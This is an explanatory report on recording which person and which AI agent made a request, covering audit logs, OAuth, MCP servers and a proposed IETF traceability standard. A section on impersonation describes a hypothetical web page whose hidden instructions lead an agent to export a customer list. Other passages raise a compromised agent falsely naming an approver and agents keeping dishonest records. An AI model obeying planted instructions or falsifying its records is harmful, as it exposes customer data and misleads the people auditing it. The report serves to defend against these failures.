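An administrator can address both causes by raising the log's level of detail and using separate accounts to distinguish the agents. For the first, Kubo points to a sample configuration from Rancher, a cluster management tool, that sets the level to `RequestResponse`. Both changes help only with later incidents. Kubo quotes a warning from the infrastructure company Qovery that "identity cannot be retro-fitted onto audit events that were already written".

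Even with both remedies, the log would identify only a service account, not the person who requested a change. Recording full requests and responses also takes up storage and copies any customer data or passwords they contain into the log.

### A run ID in a header

A cheaper way to record the requester uses a field that Kubernetes already logs. Software that calls a web service normally describes itself in a header named `User-Agent`. DevToCash's *Audit Trails for DevOps AI Agents* (2026), a technical guide, explains that Kubernetes copies this header into every audit entry, even at the `Metadata` level. The program that runs the agent can therefore add a run ID and the name of the person who approved the action. If Bob approved shutting down the shop's checkout program for maintenance, a simplified entry might read:

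```text
02:13:41  patch  deployment=checkout  account=ops-agent
          userAgent="ops-agent/1.4.2 run=r-9127 approver=bob"
```

With this header, the Kubo team could have separated its agents' tasks without raising the level of detail, even though they shared an account.

The caller writes the header, so it provides what DevToCash calls "attribution, not authentication". A compromised agent could claim that Bob approved the change, though it couldn't use another service account without that account's credential. The method also fails if the agent uses `kubectl`, the standard command-line tool for Kubernetes, which has no option for setting the header.

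For stronger evidence, the program that controls the agent can use Kubernetes's impersonation feature. The program calls the API with its own credential, asks to act as the agent's account, and attaches the approver's name. Kubernetes checks that the program may do this, then records the name in a separate part of the log entry. The permission is powerful, so DevToCash would limit it to one account and keep it away from the agent. Kubernetes still relies on the controlling program to supply the right name.

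DevToCash also keeps a ledger with one permanent record per run. Companies usually delete the detailed traces of an agent's steps after 7 to 30 days but keep audit logs for years. Without the ledger, a run ID in an old audit entry might not match any other surviving record.

### What AWS records when an agent uses a role

An agent on AWS, Amazon's cloud, often works through a *role*, an identity with its own permissions that a program takes on for a limited time. CloudTrail, the AWS log of API calls, then records the role, which may be the same for every request.

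Two further fields can link a call to a run and a person. A program that takes on a role gives the session a name, and it can also set a value called `SourceIdentity`. DevToCash puts the run ID in the session name and the approver in `SourceIdentity`. If Bob approves the deletion of an old backup, the entry could contain, in simplified form:

```text
02:20:07  delete  object=backup-0412  role=ops-agent-write  session=r-9128  sourceIdentity=bob
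```

AWS doesn't let anyone change `SourceIdentity` during a session, so the agent can't start as Bob and continue as Carol. But AWS doesn't check whether Bob approved anything. In DevToCash's sample code, the program passes in the approver it has on record, or `unapproved` if it has none. An agent that can assume the role by itself could supply any name the role's rules permit. `SourceIdentity` is better evidence if a separate program verifies Bob's approval, assumes the role, and gives the agent only the temporary credential.

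Because the value is fixed, the agent also needs a new session for each person. If it reuses Bob's session for Carol's task, CloudTrail will record the changes it makes for Carol under Bob's name.

DevToCash states that `SourceIdentity` and the session name both persist when a program uses one role to assume another. This is true of `SourceIdentity`, but the program sets the session name each time it assumes a role, so the run ID carries over only if the code includes it in the name again.

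The requester and the approver may also be different people. If Alice requests a change and Bob approves it, `sourceIdentity=bob` is correct but omits Alice. The shop could record her in its ledger under the same run ID.

### GitHub records the person and the agent

GitHub, which hosts software projects, has a coding agent called Copilot. Its audit log does identify the person who started the agent's work. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists four main fields, which might look like this if Bob asked Copilot to fix a bug:

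```json
{
  "action": "pull_request.create",
  "actor_is_agent": true,
  "agent_session_id": "session-31c9",
  "user": "bob"
}
```

GitHub defines the audit log's `user` field as the person who initiated the event. `actor_is_agent` distinguishes Copilot's pull request from one that person wrote, and `agent_session_id` links the event to a session. An administrator can filter the log for Copilot's actions over the past 180 days.

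GitHub can do this more easily than most companies because it runs the login, the agent platform and the service where the change happens, so it doesn't have to rely on another company to identify Bob. The entry identifies him as the person who started the work, but he may not have asked for every change in the pull request.

Other fields can help trace a credential. GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* lists a request ID, a token ID and a hashed token, which is a fingerprint computed from the token. If the shop finds a leaked token, it can compute the same fingerprint and search for events in which someone used the token, so GitHub doesn't have to keep the token itself in the log.

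Cantina's *Can your security platform show who the agent was acting on behalf* notes that the ordinary audit log leaves out prompts that people send to Copilot from their own computers. In July 2026, GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* announced a separate feed of prompts, responses and tool calls, including those from code editors such as Visual Studio Code. A company can send the feed to its own log system, but the preview covers only certain kinds of enterprise account.

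Records in the new feed may be hard to match to the old log. Each record contains a user ID, a time and the text of the request or response, but GitHub's list of fields doesn't include `agent_session_id`. Unless the text contains the session's ID, an investigator might have to match Bob's prompts to Copilot's actions by user and time. If Bob had two sessions running at once, a prompt could match either one. GitHub also cuts long texts to keep each record within 1 MB.

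The link may also break when the agent uses a tool outside GitHub. Cantina, which sells a security platform, lists session IDs that change or disappear between tools as a common failure. If Copilot called the shop's ticketing system through a shared account, GitHub's log could still connect Bob to the session, but no one could connect him to the ticket unless the ticketing system stored the session ID.

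### When the log names only the user

Impersonation causes the opposite problem, because the log records Alice but not the agent. In an example from Auth0, an employee asks an agent to summarize sales data, the agent reads the data with the employee's stored token, and Salesforce's log shows what looks like ordinary access by that employee.

The consequences are worse when the agent does something the employee never wanted. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes a hypothetical web page whose hidden instructions lead an agent to export a customer list at two in the morning. The company's security software records a permitted export by an employee with valid access. An investigator might suspect the employee of theft.

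Darinor writes that no field anywhere would show that a machine did this. That is probably too strong, since many services also log the application that obtained the token, or a network address that belongs to a server. But an application's name doesn't show whether Alice clicked a button in it or an agent was running unattended.

Auth0's remedy is to keep better records at the identity provider. Its Token Vault stores users' tokens for outside services, and agents retrieve a token each time they need one. The retrieval leaves an entry of its own, shortly before the refund:

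```text
Identity provider  02:00:12  token retrieved  user=alice  client=billing-agent  run=r-9140
Payments API       02:00:14  refund  order=4530  amount=180.00  user=alice
```

The two-second gap suggests that the agent issued the refund. The same gap would be weaker evidence at two in the afternoon, when Alice might be issuing refunds by hand in the payments dashboard. Auth0 acknowledges that the vault doesn't fully solve the problem. Fully solving it would require either including the run ID in the payment entry as well or using a token that names the agent.

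For sensitive actions, Auth0 also recommends asking the person each time, through a procedure called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). For a $180 refund, it would work like this:

1. The billing agent asks the identity provider for permission to issue the refund.
2. The identity provider sends a prompt to Alice's phone.
3. If she approves, the agent receives a token and calls the payments API. If she refuses or doesn't answer in time, it receives an error.
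4. The identity provider logs the request and her answer.

A record of this approval is much better evidence of what Alice wanted than a login from the week before. If she was asleep at two in the morning, there would be no approval and no refund. The shop couldn't reasonably ask her about every calendar lookup, so Auth0 suggests prompting only for actions such as sending money, exporting customer data and deleting files. Auth0 sells both features, but CIBA is an open standard that other login systems can use.

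### The IETF session on traceability

Everything described so far depends on each company inventing its own run ID and getting other systems to store it. A group of engineers wants the IETF to standardize this. Kühlewind (2026) requested a session on the subject in May, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. She argued that existing logs and login standards each capture part of what happens, but no common method connects a user's intent to the chain of agents and the final action. The IETF declined the request on July 6.

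The IETF held a *birds of a feather* session at its November meeting in San Francisco. Engineers use these sessions to discuss whether the IETF should take on a problem. The agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and charter of a possible working group. It also included three use cases: consumers' agents, companies that use agents to set up cloud systems, and records of spoken and written conversations.

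The September draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz is the most detailed version of the idea. The user's application, each agent and each receiving service would keep their own records, and all of them would include the same *trace ID*, which does the job of a run ID across companies. There are four kinds of record:

| Record | Example from Alice's refund |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Alice asks for the refund |
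| Delegation | The assistant gives the task to the billing agent |
| Authorization transition | Alice approves an extra permission |
| Action | The payments API issues the refund |

Following the draft's sample format, the action record could look like this, with some fields left out:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-456",
  "trace_id": "trace-4471",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "billing-agent" },
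  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "alice" },
  "action": { "target": "payments-api", "operation": "create_refund" }
}
```

`parent_id` points to the record of the request that led to the refund. An auditor could follow these references backward from the payment to Alice's message.

This would be most useful when several companies are involved. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a traveler who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveler ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. To get a refund, the traveler has to find out which agent made the mistake, but no company's log records every step.

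Because agents may keep dishonest records, the draft would have an auditor compare them with the services' records. An independent log could also confirm that a record existed at a certain time and hadn't been changed since. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that these checks can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the systems collude to deceive the auditor. The records also wouldn't stop a bad refund, because they are for use after the event.

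The draft says the human user should be the `sub` of every token for the task, but its sample token has the agent in `sub` and lists the user only as a participant. A payments API that followed the sample would look up a refund limit for the agent instead of Alice. The draft describes its field names as placeholders.

Sweeney, an engineer who replied to the May proposal on a mailing list, asked what happens when one hop uses an API key or a cookie instead of OAuth. The refund server's call to the payments API is one such hop. The draft suggests that HTTP headers could carry the trace ID and the user's name, so the refund server could send them alongside its shared key. The payments API could then log both, but it would have no more proof of Alice's name than a `requested_by` field provides.

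### The privacy objection

A trace ID that lets an auditor follow Alice's request across several companies may also let those companies track her. After the San Francisco meeting, Flanagan (2026) wrote in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that she worries about identifiers that let separate services connect one person's activities, much as advertisers already track people across websites.

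Agents could make this tracking more revealing, because a request may include the reasons behind it. An airline might learn from its website that somebody looked at flights, but a full record of an agent's task could show that the traveler has a medical condition, has a spending limit, and is going to a job interview without telling their employer, which is more than any of the companies involved needs.

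Flanagan also separates identity from authority. A service can verify that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave the permission. Suppose an outside company runs the payments API for Alice's shop. The shop's authorization server could send it a signed token like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "sub": "requester-91c2",
  "act": { "sub": "billing-agent" },
  "aud": "payments-api",
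  "refund_limit": 200,
  "exp": 1796479500
}
```

The payments company can enforce the $200 limit and log the agent without learning Alice's name. The shop keeps a private record that `requester-91c2` is Alice, so it can look her up if a customer disputes the refund. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest similar measures, such as using a different identifier for each service and replacing the list of participants with an opaque code when a request leaves the company. They also suggest that a shared log could hold only a fingerprint of a conversation, with the text stored elsewhere.

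These measures make investigations slower. The payments company would have to ask the shop who made a suspicious refund, and the shop might refuse or might have deleted the record. If Alice's code stays the same for every refund, the payments company can see that one person requested 40 refunds in an hour, but it can also build a history of her work. A new code for each refund would prevent the company from doing either.

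*Wer KI-Agenten einsetzt, muss ihr Handeln gegenüber der Aufsicht belegen können* (Ladner, 2026) reports on a paper in which international data protection authorities expect companies to give their agents distinct machine identities. This is compatible with Flanagan's objection, because a log can identify `billing-agent` without identifying the person it works for.

The objection is also much stronger for a consumer whose agent deals with many companies than for an employee who handles her employer's money. The shop has good reason to know which manager requested a refund, and Alice would expect that. It has less reason to keep her full conversation with the assistant or send her name to every outside service the agent uses.

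## What the cases share and why developers take these shortcuts

Here is what the receiving system learns in each of the main cases:

| Case | Who asked | Which agent acted | What proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several programs share one API key | Unknown | Unknown | The key, which proves only that the caller had it |
| An MCP server forwards Alice's token | Alice | The application that obtained the token, but not the server that wrote the request | Issuer's signature, for Alice and the application |
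| A Copilot Studio agent uses maker credentials | Bob, who built the agent | Unknown | Bob's stored login |
| The ServiceNow flaw | Any user the caller chose | Unknown | Nothing, since outsiders could learn both the secret and the email address |
| Claude Tag works in a shared channel | Unknown | Claude | A stored key, or a token that Anthropic signed |
| One agent hands a task to another as text | At most a name in a prompt | The key's owner, if no other program uses the key | The key, for the agent only |
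| The Kubo team's agents share a Kubernetes account | Unknown | One account for several tasks | The account's credential |

In most of these cases, a program near the start of the chain had identified the person. Copilot Studio had Dave's name, Slack had Alice's, and the assistant held a token for her. The name disappeared or changed when another program made the next call with a different credential.

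The calls also succeeded, so developers had no error to fix, as they would have if a permission had been missing. The refund went through and the log entry looked ordinary even though the call didn't identify the requester.

The biggest difference is whether anyone decided to drop the link to the requester. When the assistant passes Alice's request to the billing agent as text, it leaves out her token because no one wrote the code to send it. Anthropic, by contrast, chose to have Claude act under its own accounts in a channel, and the company offers channel permissions and session transcripts in place of the requester's name. A developer can fix the first case by passing the token along, but to fix the second, Anthropic would have to change its rule about whose permissions count.

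An agent may run on its maker's credentials by design or by accident. Bob left his login in `order-helper` after testing it, while Duffy deliberately shared his read-only access to ServiceNow with colleagues. The log looks the same in both cases, but a company can tell them apart by asking who is allowed to use the account and where the company records each requester. If nobody can answer, the link to the requester was probably lost by accident.

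Nobody seems to have published interviews asking agent developers why they chose one credential over another. The best substitutes are accounts by people who built these systems, threads in which they asked for help, and studies of their code. Login software companies also offer explanations, but they are inferring other people's reasons and have a product to sell.

### When the service accepts only a key

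Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025), in *From REST to MCP*, read the code of MCP servers from the official catalogue of July 2025. In 87 of them, every tool works by calling the vendor's ordinary web API. The servers use these credentials:

| Credential | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| API key | 42 | 48.3% |
| HTTP bearer token | 15 | 17.2% |
| Several credentials together, such as a key and a secret | 11 | 12.6% |
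| OAuth 2.0 | 9 | 10.3% |
| Cloud or command-line login | 9 | 10.3% |
| Username and password | 1 | 1.1% |

Mastouri and colleagues conclude that the servers copy the login methods of the APIs behind them. This fits how developers built the servers, since 80 of the 87 do little more than pass requests to the vendor. If the payments API takes a key, a thin wrapper around it will take a key too.

But the table shows only which credential each server uses, and a vendor may accept others. Many services offer a user login, including those behind most of the OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested. Some developers of those 42 servers may have chosen the key even though a user login was available.

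Other developers clearly had no alternative. In *MCP Server Authorization*, a thread on the forum of the software company Celigo, a customer setting up their first MCP server asks how to use OAuth and can find only API tokens. The reply is that OAuth support is "imminent" and that some clients can send a token from their settings in the meantime. Kumar and colleagues, who built a company-wide gateway for MCP servers, also had to connect an automation system that accepts only a static key.

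A service can identify the user behind a request without OAuth, though. The same gateway creates short-lived keys for an analytics platform, and each key is tied to the user who made the request. If the payments API offered keys like that, it could apply Alice's limit without changing its login method.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a larger analysis that shows a similar pattern. Of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. That OAuth share is far below the 30% that Zhou and colleagues found among servers on the public internet. A likely reason is that many open-source servers run on the user's own machine. Half of the 87 servers in the code study can run only locally, where the key may belong to the one person who uses it.

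### Did the standards arrive too late?

MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer. Its co-creator David Soria Parra recalled in an interview with MLOps Community that the original version ran entirely over standard input and output. Descope, which sells login software, infers in its guide *mcp auth spec* that early deployments needed no complex authorization because client and server ran together in a controlled environment. This explanation agrees with Soria Parra's account.

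MCP had no login framework until March 2025, so anyone who put a server online before then had to invent one. OAuth wasn't quite ready for agents either. According to the engineer Kenton Varda, quoted in Willison (2025), it was built on the assumption that a developer would register an application with each service in advance. An agent may connect to a server its developer has never heard of. MCP therefore adopted dynamic client registration, which lets a client register itself. Varda says practically nobody had implemented it before.

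But late standards don't explain every case. Token exchange dates from 2020, four years before MCP. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about APIs, argues that the methods are mature and well documented, and that developers skip them to ship sooner. ServiceNow also had stronger ways to check a chat user's identity but didn't require them.

Zhou and colleagues blame the speed of change. They think many developers built only what a client and server need to work together and left out the security checks. One of their results fits this explanation. Under MCP, clients were supposed to use PKCE, the one-time secret in a login, but 81 of the 119 OAuth servers they tested accepted a login without it or with a weakened form. A client that follows this rule can log in whether or not the server requires the secret, so ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the problem.

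Their evidence on automatic registration is weaker. They suggest that developers choose it for convenience, and note that all 1,118 servers they examined offered it, but they had selected only servers that did. Of all 2,428 OAuth servers in their scan, 46% offered it, which is still high enough to show that it is popular.

We can't tell from these cases what the developers were thinking. A check could be missing because somebody was in a hurry, didn't know the rule, or used a library that left it out.

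### The extra work of OAuth

Developers give this reason themselves. peteski22, the developer who objected to MCP's ban on forwarding tokens, collected complaints from the project's discussion pages. One proposal, which sixteen developers agreed with, would have let clients pass tokens directly. A collaborator on the project called an OAuth-based server "a bit too heavy" and expected companies to struggle with an extra login layer.

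In April 2025, Parecki (2025) responded in *oauth in mcp* to a related complaint that MCP server developers shouldn't have to build any OAuth infrastructure and should be able to hand the job to an outside service. MCP adopted that arrangement two months later.

The difference in effort is easy to see in the refund server. With a static key, the server reads one string from its settings and attaches it to every call. With OAuth, it has to:

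- send each user to a browser to log in
- keep each person's token separate from everyone else's
- renew tokens before they expire
- ask for more permissions when a tool needs them
- do something sensible when the user refuses

Mastouri and colleagues ran into this when they wrote a program that generates MCP servers from descriptions of web APIs. For an API that takes a key, the program writes a settings file with a blank for the key. For one that uses OAuth, it also has to generate a small login server that takes the user through the login, collects the token and saves it in the settings file.

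Even then, the settings file holds the token of whoever logged in. If Bob logged in and then shared the server with his team, every call would go out under his name. The system would have the same fault as maker credentials, even though the developer had implemented most of OAuth.

Two surveys asked people who work on MCP servers how hard various faults were to deal with. Owotogbe and colleagues got 55 responses from about 1,200 invitations:

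| Fault | Had met it | Called it high effort to diagnose |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication, such as a missing or expired token | 55% | 21% |
| Token validation, such as a wrong audience | 42% | 32% |
| Authorization, such as a missing permission check | 40% | 33% |

In the survey, 33% of the people who had encountered an authorization and token validation fault rated it high-effort. Only one of the other 26 kinds of fault had a larger share, but the sample is small. About 22 people had encountered an authorization fault, so 33% is roughly seven people.

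The other survey, in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), had 41 usable responses. Tool authentication ranked as the most laborious of 29 kinds of fault to fix, but opinion was split. The percentages are consistent with 23 answers, of which 12 were "low effort", 3 "medium" and 8 "high". Opinion may have varied because the category includes everything from an incorrect key to a mismatched login flow.

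Both surveys asked about faults that people had noticed. They support the claim that login code is troublesome, but neither asked whether the trouble had led anyone to choose a shared key.

*OAuthHub* (2026) reports a small experiment on OAuth itself. Eighteen computer science students each did two programming tasks with conventional OAuth APIs and two with OAuthHub, the researchers' own alternative for giving applications access to personal data. They worked faster with OAuthHub. This suggests that OAuth could be easier to program, but the participants were students, the tasks didn't involve agents, and nobody tried the tasks with a static key.

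Once OAuth is set up, it can add very little work or delay for users. *Enterprise Identity Integration for AI-Assisted Developer Services* (2026) describes a company whose developers log in to their MCP tools once per session. After that, checking a token took about 5 milliseconds, or 25 to 35 when the server first had to fetch the signing keys, while a whole tool call took 90 to 120. The company already had a central login system that could handle the load. Speed is therefore a poor reason to avoid OAuth, and the main burden is on the people who build and maintain the login.

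API Evangelist estimates that the work takes "a few more days" than a launch schedule allows. This is a commentator's estimate, but it seems plausible for one server and one service. Hosting a server for many people who use several services is harder.

### MCP servers for scientific computing

*Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (Pan, Chard and colleagues, August 2025) gives the most detailed first-hand account of this problem. It describes MCP servers that let agents use Globus, a service researchers use to move files and run programs at computing centers. In one demonstration, an agent compared bacterial proteins by running parts of the analysis on supercomputers at two centers.

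Globus uses OAuth. A hosted MCP server would have had to receive each researcher's tokens securely, renew them during long jobs, and go back for new permissions whenever the agent needed another service. Pan and colleagues found that this added too much complexity. They ran the servers on the user's side instead, in an environment the user already trusted, and wrapped every call to Globus in code that handles the login:

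1. The researcher's agent calls a tool on the local server.
2. If the researcher hasn't logged in to Globus yet, the login code starts the process.
3. If the tool needs a permission that the current token lacks, the code asks the researcher for it.
4. The server calls Globus with the researcher's own token.

This avoids the hard part of OAuth, and because each local server serves one researcher, Globus can still identify who authorized the job and apply that researcher's permissions. It may not be able to distinguish a job started by an agent from one started by the researcher.

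The drawback is that every researcher has to run their own servers. A lab can't set up one server for all its members, and a job that depends on a server on someone's laptop may stop when the laptop shuts down or goes to sleep.

### Has hosting become easier since then?

This work has generally become easier. Pan and colleagues planned to try a new feature in FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers, that connects a hosted server to an outside login system. Later MCP revisions also helped by letting servers request permissions as tools need them and by removing sessions, although a hosted server still has to manage users' tokens.

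The gateway that Kumar and colleagues run keeps each user's token on the server and gives the client only a *session handle*, a meaningless string that the gateway can match to the token. When the token expires, the gateway renews it without another login.

That works for one company with one login system. Researchers often use computing centers that belong to different institutions, each with its own rules. Pan and colleagues listed hosting across such boundaries as an open problem. Globus is working on the subject, and its *ISS26* conference page lists an April 2026 talk on login and access management for scientific AI systems.

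Its MCP server still seems to be meant for local use. Globus's instructions, as a directory of MCP servers reproduces them, have the user's AI application start the server with a command on the same machine. They also let the user supply a client ID and secret through environment variables. Logging in with only those would normally identify a registered application instead of a person, so a lab that shared them would again have an account that doesn't show who made each request. Pan and colleagues don't appear to have published results from a hosted version.

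### Runs that outlast a login

A static key is also attractive when there is no browser for logging in. *Arc MCP Auth*, a page for staff at the Arc Institute, offers API keys for agents that run on a remote machine or as scheduled jobs, so they can use Arc's MCP servers without an interactive login.

These keys are better than most because they are short-lived and staff create them after signing in with their institute account, so Arc can in principle record who owns each one. But each key works on every Arc MCP server, so a thief who steals it from one server could use it on all the others.

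Remote machines and scheduled jobs pose different problems. If Alice is working on a remote machine, she can still approve a login. The gateway that Kumar and colleagues describe lets her do so on a second device, such as her laptop, while the remote machine waits for the token. When a scheduled job runs at two in the morning, a different login screen won't help because she isn't available to approve the login.

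The first version of their own system served only logged-in users. Teams then asked for nightly summaries and other unattended jobs, which couldn't complete a consent screen, so the builders added service accounts. They also prevented unattended programs from obtaining a token for a user. Anthropic gives the same reason for Claude Tag's accounts, and Copilot Studio's background agents long had to use their maker's login.

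This explanation is sound, but it covers only unattended work. Alice was logged in when she asked for the $86 refund, and so was Dave when he asked `order-helper` for a phone number. Developers may build for the unattended case and then reuse the same service account when a user is present, because one path is easier to maintain than two.

### Several people, one agent

When several people direct one agent, no single person's login suits every request. Anthropic says this is why Claude has its own accounts in a channel.

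This explains why developers use a service account, but not why the requester's name is missing. The gateway that Kumar and colleagues run also uses service accounts, but it would refuse Dave's refund because it checks the requester first.

A shared Slack thread is harder because two people may build a request together, but Claude Tag's personal connectors already depend on knowing who asked.

### Defaults and old habits with secrets

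*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research, reports that many agent frameworks guide developers to store API keys in unencrypted environment variables. A developer who follows this guidance gets a working agent whose users all share the same key.

Huang and colleagues, who measured how often MCP servers fail to tell their callers apart, attribute the problem to a lack of common building blocks. On an Android phone, the operating system asks the user for permission before any application can use the camera. MCP has no equivalent, so each server's developer has to write the permission checks. Toolkits such as FastMCP offer a login, but the developer has to turn it on and set it up.

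These are researchers' inferences from documentation and code. They fit another result from the study of 87 servers, 64 of which offer all their tools, with no setting to turn any off. Mastouri and colleagues interpret this as a preference for simplicity over control.

Defaults matter most when users can't see them. ServiceNow, for example, gave every customer the same secret, and customers had little reason to suspect it. Defaults matter less when someone wants the shortcut, as Duffy did. No study seems to compare agents built before and after a product changed its default, so nobody knows how much a safer default would help.

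Programmers were putting passwords and keys directly in their code, and publishing that code by mistake, long before agents existed. *Agent Authenticator* cites a 2026 survey of public GitHub pages that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in 2025. Leaks of secrets for AI services rose by 81%. The survey also found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117, or about 9%, still worked.

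Developers are tempted to put keys in files for the same reason they were in older software. The key works immediately, and anyone who copies the file gets a working program. The API Evangelist blog also says that "a static key wired into an env var demos today", and describes MCP servers as a repeat of the quick, disposable APIs that companies once built.

The usual remedies apply less well here. Security teams tell programmers to keep secrets out of code, store them in a protected vault and replace them often. These steps make theft harder, but they don't identify who made a request to the payments API. Even if the shop kept the `shop-backend` credential in a vault and changed it every night, Alice's refunds would still look like Carol's in the API's records.

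Leaked keys are also easier to find than shared ones. A scanner can recognize a key's pattern in a public file and warn its owner, but it cannot detect from the key alone that thirty people use it.

### Who pays for the missing name

The person who picks a shared key usually gets a working agent that day. Someone else deals with the problems later, such as an investigator who has to explain a refund or an administrator who has to cut off one employee's access.

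Kumar and colleagues describe how this happened in a large company. A team could set up an MCP server in an afternoon with whatever login method it chose, or with none if it reasoned that the server was "internal only". Each choice saved one team some work, but together they left the company with no common rules about who could call what, logs in a dozen formats, and no way to remove a departing employee's access without contacting every team.

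The company noticed the value of a common record during a security review, when reviewers asked what every agent had done for every user in the past month. One search of the gateway's log gave the answer, which nobody could have found before the gateway existed. Similarly, on a smaller scale, the Kubo team discovered what its Kubernetes log lacked only after something had gone wrong.

These accounts come from people who dealt with the problem firsthand, though Kumar and colleagues were also making the case for a gateway. The survey by Owotogbe and colleagues offers some independent support. Of the respondents who had encountered an authorization fault, 73% called it major or critical, so developers don't seem indifferent to security. Yet such faults are less common in public bug reports than problems with tools or data formats. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest that authorization faults may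 surface instead in private audits and incident reviews, which often take place long after the developer has moved on.

*Agent Authenticator* found four kinds of failure across five security incidents: missing attribution, exposed secrets, excessive permissions, and safeguards that run inside the agent they are supposed to control. A developer who tests an agent might notice an excessive permission, but missing attribution is harder to notice because usually only one person is testing and everyone knows who it is.

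### What each fix would leave broken

Each cause has a different remedy, and none of the remedies would repair every case:

| Cause | Who gives this reason | What would remove it | Cases that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service accepts only static keys | Developers, for particular services; researchers infer it more widely | User logins, or keys tied to one user | Maker credentials, forwarded tokens, text handoffs, Claude Tag |
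| Standards came late | MCP's co-creator, for the local origins; researchers and vendors infer the rest | Updates to old servers, and finished standards for chains of several agents | Key-only services, maker credentials, Claude Tag |
| OAuth takes extra work | Developers | Ready-made logins in toolkits and gateways | Key-only services, unattended runs, Claude Tag |
| The run outlasts the login | Developers and Anthropic | An account for the agent, with a record of who set up the run | Every case in which the person is present |
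| Several people share the agent | Anthropic | Proof of the requester, sent along with the agent's own credential | Every case in which one person's token would have been enough |
| Defaults favor the shortcut | Researchers, from documentation and code | Separate secrets for each customer, and user logins that are on from the start | Deliberate choices such as Duffy's, and Claude Tag |
| Nobody owns the problem | The builders of one gateway | A team that must approve each agent's login before launch | Key-only services, and designs that the team approves |

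Claude Tag appears in the last column so often because Anthropic's choice wasn't a shortcut. Better tools would make it easier to send Alice's name to the payments API, but Anthropic or its customers would first have to decide that the API should receive it.

A gateway deals with several causes at once. It takes the login work away from each team, gives one group responsibility for the result, and can check a person's permissions before it uses a service account. A small company may not want one, since somebody has to run it and every agent stops if the gateway fails.

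Alice's shop should find out what the payments API can accept before it rebuilds anything else. If the API accepts only `shop-backend`, the shop could add OAuth to the assistant, the billing agent and the refund server, and the API would still not receive her name. If the API can accept a key for each user, enforcing Alice's limit might take only a few days' work. If it accepts only one key for the whole company, the refund server or a gateway has to enforce the limit, and the shop has to make sure that no other program can use the key.
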